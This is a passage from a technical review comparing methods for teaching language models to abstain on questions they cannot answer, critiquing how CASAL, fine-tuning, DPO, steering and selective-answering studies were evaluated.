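Some replies contain both a refusal and an answer. One states that the model has no information about a Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, then describes another duke with a similar name who "might match your query". This reply counts as an abstention because it contains "do not have", but it could still give a user a false belief. A language-model judge, or a person reading a sample of a few hundred replies, could measure how often this happens with each method.

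Phrase matching is also likely to detect one method's refusals more reliably than the other's. CASAL doesn't train on any wording, so its refusals keep the original model's style, whereas SFT models learn the style of their training examples. If the phrase list fits one style better, the model with that style will appear to abstain more often even if both abstain at the same rate.

### How the other methods were trained

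The SFT training data combined answers the model should give with examples of refusals. The team kept a refusal only if it had a "steering-derived refusal score" of 1, which suggests that they took the refusals from a steered model and discarded replies that contained none of the listed phrases.

If so, SFT wasn't trained on the unknown questions where steering failed, while CASAL was trained on all the unknown questions in its data. This could put SFT at a disadvantage on the questions where it is hardest to stop the model from answering. But training on replies that contain the listed phrases should help SFT do well on a test that checks for those phrases.

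The description of DPO is more puzzling. The preferred reply in each pair has a refusal score of 0 and the other has a score of 1, so the model learns to prefer answering to refusing. This makes sense for known questions, but for the question about the Bavarian mayor, it would teach the model to prefer inventing a name to admitting that it doesn't know.

DPO can't have worked that way on the unknown questions, because the trained model hallucinated on only 18.3% of those in EntityQA, fewer than the SFT model. The team may have reversed the pairs for unknown questions without saying so, but a reader can't be sure what the DPO results represent. The team also doesn't describe GRPO's training data or reward, even though GRPO is CASAL's closest competitor on EntityQA. Liang and colleagues found that a small change in the reward for abstaining can greatly change how often a model over-refuses.

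Yang and colleagues may not have tuned the methods equally either. For CASAL, they searched over learning rates and steering strengths at many layers, and they chose the layer by steering the model and checking hallucination and accuracy. For SFT and DPO, they give a single learning rate of 0.0004 and report no results for others. They don't specify which questions they used to choose CASAL's settings. If these included EntityQA questions, the transfer test would not be fully held out.

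CASAL does not test R-Tuning or CRaFT. Its SFT model is similar to the refusal version of R-Tuning, since both train on correct answers to known questions and refusals for unknown ones, but R-Tuning uses a standard refusal instead of whatever a steered model wrote. CRaFT removes some of the conflicting examples that cause over-refusal. The SFT model's over-refusal rate of 29.8% on EntityQA may therefore reflect this particular training set more than abstention fine-tuning in general. Running R-Tuning and CRaFT with the same labels would take fairly little compute.

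### Comparison with run-time steering

Yang and colleagues also compared CASAL with contrastive activation addition across a range of layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, a fixed-vector method that Raj also used, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

Run-time steering and CASAL both greatly reduced hallucination on unknown questions and worked best in layers 10 to 20. With run-time steering, accuracy on known questions fell from about 90% to about 10% by layer 30, while CASAL stayed fairly accurate on them throughout the middle layers.

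The text describes a significant increase in refusals of known questions when the vector is added in later layers, but the figure's caption has refusals staying at about 10% to 15% for both methods in all layers. CASAL's accuracy in the middle layers also differs between the two, with one giving it as above 80% and the other as roughly 70% to 80%.

The disagreement about refusals affects the explanation for the fall in accuracy. If refusals rose, the vector probably pushed known questions over the model's threshold for abstaining, as the linear model predicts. If they stayed at 15% while accuracy fell to 10%, most replies must have been wrong, unreadable, or refusals in words that weren't on the list. Steering at layer 30 would then have damaged the model's answers instead of making it too cautious.

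Layer 30 is also a poor choice for steering, since it is near the end of the network, and nobody choosing a layer by accuracy on known questions would pick it. A fairer comparison would use the best layer and strength for each method and compare hallucination rates at the same over-refusal rate. The fall to 10% shows that run-time steering is sensitive to the layer, but it doesn't show how far behind CASAL run-time steering would be after careful tuning.

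This comparison of CASAL with contrastive activation addition wasn't run across datasets, so it provides no direct evidence about which method transfers better. It also changes two things at once, because CASAL puts the intervention into the weights and makes it depend on the question, while contrastive activation addition does neither. The dependence on the question is probably the more important difference, because a run-time method with a good detector could also avoid intervening on questions the model can answer.

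Researchers could test this by training a linear probe on the same layer 16 activations and using its output to decide whether to add or subtract the vector at run time. If this method matched CASAL on EntityQA, the choice between changing activations and changing weights would be mainly a matter of convenience. A better result from CASAL would mean that training the layer had captured something the probe did not.

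### Cost and amount of data

CASAL is also interesting for its data efficiency. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat SFT, DPO and GRPO trained on 12,800, as measured by hallucination on unknown questions. The problems with phrase matching and tuning apply here too, but they are less likely to account for a twentyfold difference in training data than for a few percentage points on EntityQA.

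Yang and colleagues also estimate that CASAL needs about 30 times less computation per token than LoRA. If N is the number of weights in the model's layers, their estimates per training token are:

| Method | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 6N |
| LoRA | 2N |
| CASAL | 0.06N |

LoRA runs the whole model to find the probability of each word, while CASAL trains one matrix on stored activations. The compute estimate for LoRA is too low because it leaves out passing gradients back through the frozen weights. Including that step would raise the estimate to roughly 4N and double CASAL's advantage.

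However, the figure for CASAL covers only the training step. Recording the activations first requires running the model up to layer 16, which takes about N operations per token, more than five times the 0.18N for all three passes through the training data. If LoRA also made three passes, CASAL would need about a fifth of LoRA's total compute under the lower estimate for LoRA and a tenth under the higher one. Counting the ten sampled answers per question would narrow the gap further, though every method in the comparison needs those for its labels.

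Each CASAL run took two to five minutes on one Nvidia H100, so a developer who can collect a few hundred questions with reference answers from a new domain could retrain the layer on them instead of relying on transfer from TriviaQA. Comparing the two approaches on EntityQA, with the same test questions and a better judge, would show how much the extra labels help.

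## Other comparisons of steering with fine-tuning on the same tests

CASAL's transfer tests did not include run-time steering. Two other evaluations compare steering and fine-tuning on the same models, with some change between training and test, but neither measures whether a model can recognize that it lacks an answer.

### Declining questions about a chosen concept

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tried to make models decline every question about harmless concepts, such as rivers. With harmful concepts, it would have been hard to separate the effect of each technique from that of the models' existing safety training.

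The concepts come from YAGO 4.5, a knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them). Vasisht and colleagues started from products, people, places, organizations and creative works, then followed the graph's "is a" links down as many as six levels to get 394 concepts. For rivers, for example, the graph includes a narrower concept (the Nile), a broader one (water bodies) and a sibling (oceans). GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each concept, and the team kept 30 of them for testing.

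Their benchmark, SELECT, has three measures:

- The abstention rate is the share of questions about the chosen concept that the model declines.
- Generalization is the share of questions about narrower concepts that it declines.
- Specificity is the share of questions about broader and sibling concepts that it doesn't decline.

A model that has to avoid rivers should therefore decline a question about the Nile but answer one about the Pacific.

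The team set up each technique separately for every concept. The simplest was a prompt naming the concept to avoid, either alone or with six worked examples. Steering was conditional, so the model refused only when a detector recognized the concept:

1. Collect 20 questions about the concept, including five about narrower concepts, and 20 unrelated questions, including five about broader or sibling concepts. Set aside five from each group for validation.
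2. Pair every related question with every unrelated one, subtract their activations, and take the main direction of these differences as the concept vector.
3. Use the validation questions to choose up to three layers and a similarity threshold for the detector.
4. Build a refusal vector from 128 pairs of harmful and harmless requests.
5. Add the refusal vector whenever a new question passes the threshold.

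The team adjusted the layers and strength of the refusal vector until the model refused more than 90% of 40 harmless questions. The detector therefore probably caused most of the cases in which the steered model failed to decline.

For SFT, they took 20 questions about the chosen concept and 20 about narrower concepts, and generated eight refusals for each question. They trained on these 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary answers to questions about other things. For DPO, they trained the SFT model further on 960 pairs of replies. They tested all the techniques on four open-weight models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), but tested only prompting on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

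### Steering declined too little and SFT too much

The table shows averages for the four open-weight models. The last column, calculated from each model's published rates, is the average sensitivity (d′) for telling narrower concepts, which the model should decline, from broader and sibling ones, which it should answer.

| Technique | Declined: chosen concept | Declined: narrower concepts | Declined: broader and sibling concepts | d′ |
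|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 78% | 54% | 21% | 1.1 |
| Prompt with examples | 92% | 72% | 33% | 1.4 |
| Conditional steering | 87% | 61% | 14% | 1.4 |
| SFT | 87% | 79% | 31% | 1.3 |
| SFT followed by DPO | 63% | 46% | 15% | 1.0 |

Vasisht and colleagues report that abstention falls on narrower concepts by 21% to 26% with prompting and steering, but by only 7% with SFT. These figures are percentage points. In relative terms, abstention fell by about 30% with steering and about 8% with SFT.

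They also report an average gap between generalization and specificity of 26% to 47% for prompting and steering, compared with 10% for SFT. The published rates reproduce these figures too, but don't support the conclusion that steering leads to over-refusal. In all four models, steering's specificity was higher than its generalization, so the gap came from steering declining too few questions about narrower concepts. In every model, SFT declined more questions about broader and sibling concepts than steering did.

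The gap is also a poor measure of quality. A model that refused half of all questions at random would score 50% on both generalization and specificity, and so have a gap of zero.

Sensitivity was almost the same for steering (1.40) and SFT (1.34). SFT was therefore no better at distinguishing questions it should refuse from questions it should answer, but it refused more of both. Lowering the detector's threshold would probably have brought steering's refusal rates on both kinds of question close to SFT's.

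The results differed for 156 combinations of concepts, such as books about people. Steering declined 73% of questions about narrower combinations and 36% about broader and sibling ones, while SFT declined 90% and 52%. Steering now does better on the gap, at 10 points against 43 for SFT, but SFT does better on d′, at 1.3 against 1.0, even though it refused about half of the questions it should have answered.

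In Llama 3.1, abstention under prompting and steering fell by 20% to 60% from concepts one level below the target concept to those five levels below it. With fine-tuning, it stayed level or rose. Missing knowledge about the concepts only partly explains why abstention didn't always spread to narrower ones. When asked whether each narrower concept belonged to the broader one, the models were wrong in only about 35% of the cases where abstention failed to spread.

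Some of SFT's advantage may come from its training data, which included 20 questions about narrower concepts, while steering used only five. If one of the 20 was about the Nile, declining other questions about the Nile barely counts as transfer.

The team tested one change of format on Llama 3.1, with 30 concepts, by wrapping questions in ten known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions). Under the most damaging jailbreak, abstention on the chosen concept fell from 95% to 0.3% with steering and from 80% to 0.3% with SFT. It fell least when the model was prompted with examples, from 97% to 67%. Neither steering nor fine-tuning had an advantage over the other against jailbreaks, though jailbreaks are much harsher than a change from open answers to multiple choice.

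### Spreading a rule and recognizing ignorance

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the model should decline. To apply a rule about rivers to the Nile, a model only has to recognize that the Nile is a river. But the subject of a question doesn't determine whether the model knows the answer. A model may know who was mayor of Munich in 1911 but not who was mayor of a small town nearby, and a detector for questions about Bavarian mayors would treat both questions the same.

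A model could therefore score perfectly on SELECT without any ability to recognize its own ignorance.

SFT's tendency to spread refusals to neighbouring concepts may still be relevant. The refusal version of R-Tuning also refused many more known questions in new domains than in its training domains. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning on refusals makes a model refuse whatever resembles its training examples, but they could have different causes.

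### A broader test of steering methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and SFT, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 500 target behaviours, each requiring the model to work a particular concept into its replies to ordinary instructions.

These targets don't include abstention or hallucination. The suite includes TruthfulQA and the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, but only to measure side effects, namely whether steering a model towards an unrelated concept makes it less truthful or more cautious.

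For each concept, the team generated 72 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair expressing the concept and the other avoiding it. GPT-4o-mini scored the tested models' replies from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept, how relevant they were to the instruction and how fluent they were. The suite averages 11 side effects, including losses in relevance, fluency, knowledge and maths.

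Side effects generally grew with the strength of steering. Any steering method that expressed the concept more than a prompt written by another language model also caused more side effects. The team checked this by giving the 11 side effects a million sets of random weights. The result held in more than 99.8% of cases for both models, but in only 89% and 92% when the weights were concentrated on a few side effects.

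Prompting should therefore be a baseline in work on abstention too, as Zhu and colleagues' results on Natural Questions also suggest.

To test the methods on out-of-distribution prompts, Yang, Jiang and colleagues chose one strength for each method in English, then used the same strength for instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The next table shows the improvement over the unsteered model in an overall score, which is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The percentage is the share of the English improvement that remained in the other languages.

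| Method | Gemma 2 2B, English → other languages | Gemma 2 9B, English → other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.84 → 0.85 (100%) | 1.03 → 0.98 (95%) |
| A-PSR | 0.95 → 0.87 (92%) | 1.18 → 1.13 (96%) |
| LoRA | 0.80 → 0.74 (92%) | 0.69 → 0.65 (94%) |
| SFT | 0.73 → 0.49 (68%) | 0.59 → 0.49 (83%) |
| Difference in means | 0.22 → 0.10 (46%) | 0.35 → 0.30 (88%) |

A-PSR, the strongest steering method here, learns its directions through training and adjusts their strength at each token. It transferred about as well as LoRA and better than SFT. Researchers build most abstention vectors from the plain difference in means, which was much weaker than either form of fine-tuning. In the 9B model, the difference in means kept a larger share of its improvement in the other languages than SFT did, but only because its improvement was smaller to begin with. Its improvement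 in those languages was still smaller than SFT's.

In the 2B model, steering with the difference in means made replies express the concept as much in the other languages as in English, but the method's overall score fell because it damaged the text more. The loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. An abstention vector could likewise keep producing refusals in a new domain while making the remaining answers worse.

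The choice of layer may explain why the difference in means did so badly in the smaller model. The team added single-layer vectors at layer 20 in both models. Layer 20 is about halfway through the 9B model but more than three-quarters of the way through the 2B model. Searching over layers might have narrowed the gap with fine-tuning.

Steering also had no consistent advantage when training data were scarce. With 24 labelled examples per concept, difference-in-means steering improved the 9B model's overall score by 0.21, compared with 0.09 for LoRA and 0.32 for SFT. For the 2B model, the improvements were 0.03 with steering, 0.39 with LoRA and 0.37 with SFT.

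A new language also changes less than a new domain does, because the model has to express the same concept in both languages. In a new domain, whether the model should abstain depends on what it knows about the new questions.

### The missing direct test

Searches of arXiv found no study that compares a run-time abstention vector with R-Tuning, or a similar method, on the same held-out knowledge questions. Recent work on steering mostly uses other baselines. Itai and colleagues compare their vectors only with other vectors, and Hasanov and colleagues compare steering with prompts and rejection methods.

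The closest study uses a filter outside the model instead of steering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare R-Tuning and two reinforcement learning methods, TruthRL and UCPO, with selective answering, in which the model always writes an answer and a separate confidence estimator determines whether to withhold it. The comparison covers three models and three factual question sets.

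An abstention-trained model usually answers a fixed share of questions, known as its coverage, so the team adjusts the filter to answer the same share. They then compare the error rate on those answers. If c is the coverage and r₀ is the original model's error rate on all the questions, the error rate on the answered questions is:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c)·G_dis

G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have answered wrongly. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turns into right ones, divided by the number of questions answered.

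Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A filter withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 wrong answers out of 70, or 23%. If a trained model abstains on the same 30 questions but also corrects five of the remaining wrong answers, it has 11 wrong out of 70, or 16%. Its lower error rate makes it look better at abstaining than the filter, although both withheld answers to the same questions.

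On average, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a filter based on the probability of the answer and 84.6% for one based on the entropy of sampled answers, which Ji and colleagues also used. TruthRL still outperformed the entropy filter because it gave better answers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained the models only to answer correctly and added a filter based on the models' activations. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 8.1 percentage points lower than with R-Tuning, 9.4 points lower than with UCPO and 1.5 points lower than with TruthRL. Much of this reduction came from better answers, since selective answering had a lower error rate with the accuracy training than without it in 81 of 90 comparisons.

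These results are encouraging for steering gated by a good detector, because a detector outside the model can be about as good as a model trained to abstain at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. But they don't show that a steering vector would turn the detector's output into abstentions without damaging other answers. A filter avoids this problem by withholding the answer.

### How closely each comparison matches a fair test

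The next table shows how well each comparison meets the conditions for a matched test. CASAL appears twice because its paper compares it separately with fine-tuning and with a fixed vector.

| Condition | CASAL against fine-tuning | CASAL against a fixed vector | Vasisht and colleagues | Yang, Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing knowledge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
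| Run-time steering against fine-tuning | No, CASAL changes the weights | Only against CASAL | Yes | Yes |
| Same base model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same labels and source data | Partly | Probably | Partly | Partly |
| Settings chosen only on the source domain | Unclear | Unclear | Mostly | Yes for languages, but chosen on the English test prompts |
| Held-out domain | Yes | No | Partly | New languages only |
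| Same test questions and judge | Yes, but a weak judge | Yes, but a weak judge | Yes, with some judging errors | Same judge, but fewer concepts for SFT |
| Equal over-refusal | No | No | No | Doesn't apply |

When Yang and colleagues compared CASAL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the way they chose SFT's training data and searched for settings probably favoured CASAL, while their phrase-matching judge could have favoured either method. The difference in over-refusal matters less, because CASAL reportedly did better than SFT on both hallucination and over-refusal.

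The comparison with a fixed vector is probably unfair to run-time steering if readers focus on the late layers. Without a held-out dataset, we can't tell which method any bias in transfer would favor, because either could lose more of its performance on new questions.

In SELECT, the extra training questions about narrower concepts give SFT an advantage on generalization. SFT also refuses more readily, which raises its generalization and lowers its specificity, so each measure alone favours a different technique. The judge detects refusals by matching phrases, with an extra rule for replies that refuse and then answer anyway. It wrongly counted 8.8% of answers in a hand-labelled sample as refusals. If these errors are equally common for every technique, they make the techniques look more alike than they are.

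SteerScope chooses each steering strength on the English test prompts, which slightly inflates steering's English results and makes the loss in other languages look larger than it would with a separate validation set. The fixed layer probably puts single-layer steering at a disadvantage, at least in the 2B model. The language test uses only 13 to 15 concepts for SFT, compared with 50 for the other methods, which adds noise but no obvious bias.

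Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer more questions correctly, while steering usually starts from the original model. Even if a study matched all the conditions in the table, comparing hallucination rates could therefore favour fine-tuning when both methods were equally good at recognizing unknown questions. One solution is to train a copy of the model on answers alone, steer that copy, and compare it with a model trained on the same answers plus refusals. Researchers should also report results for the unsteered copy and use the original model's labels for both methods, to show any change in what the copy can answer.
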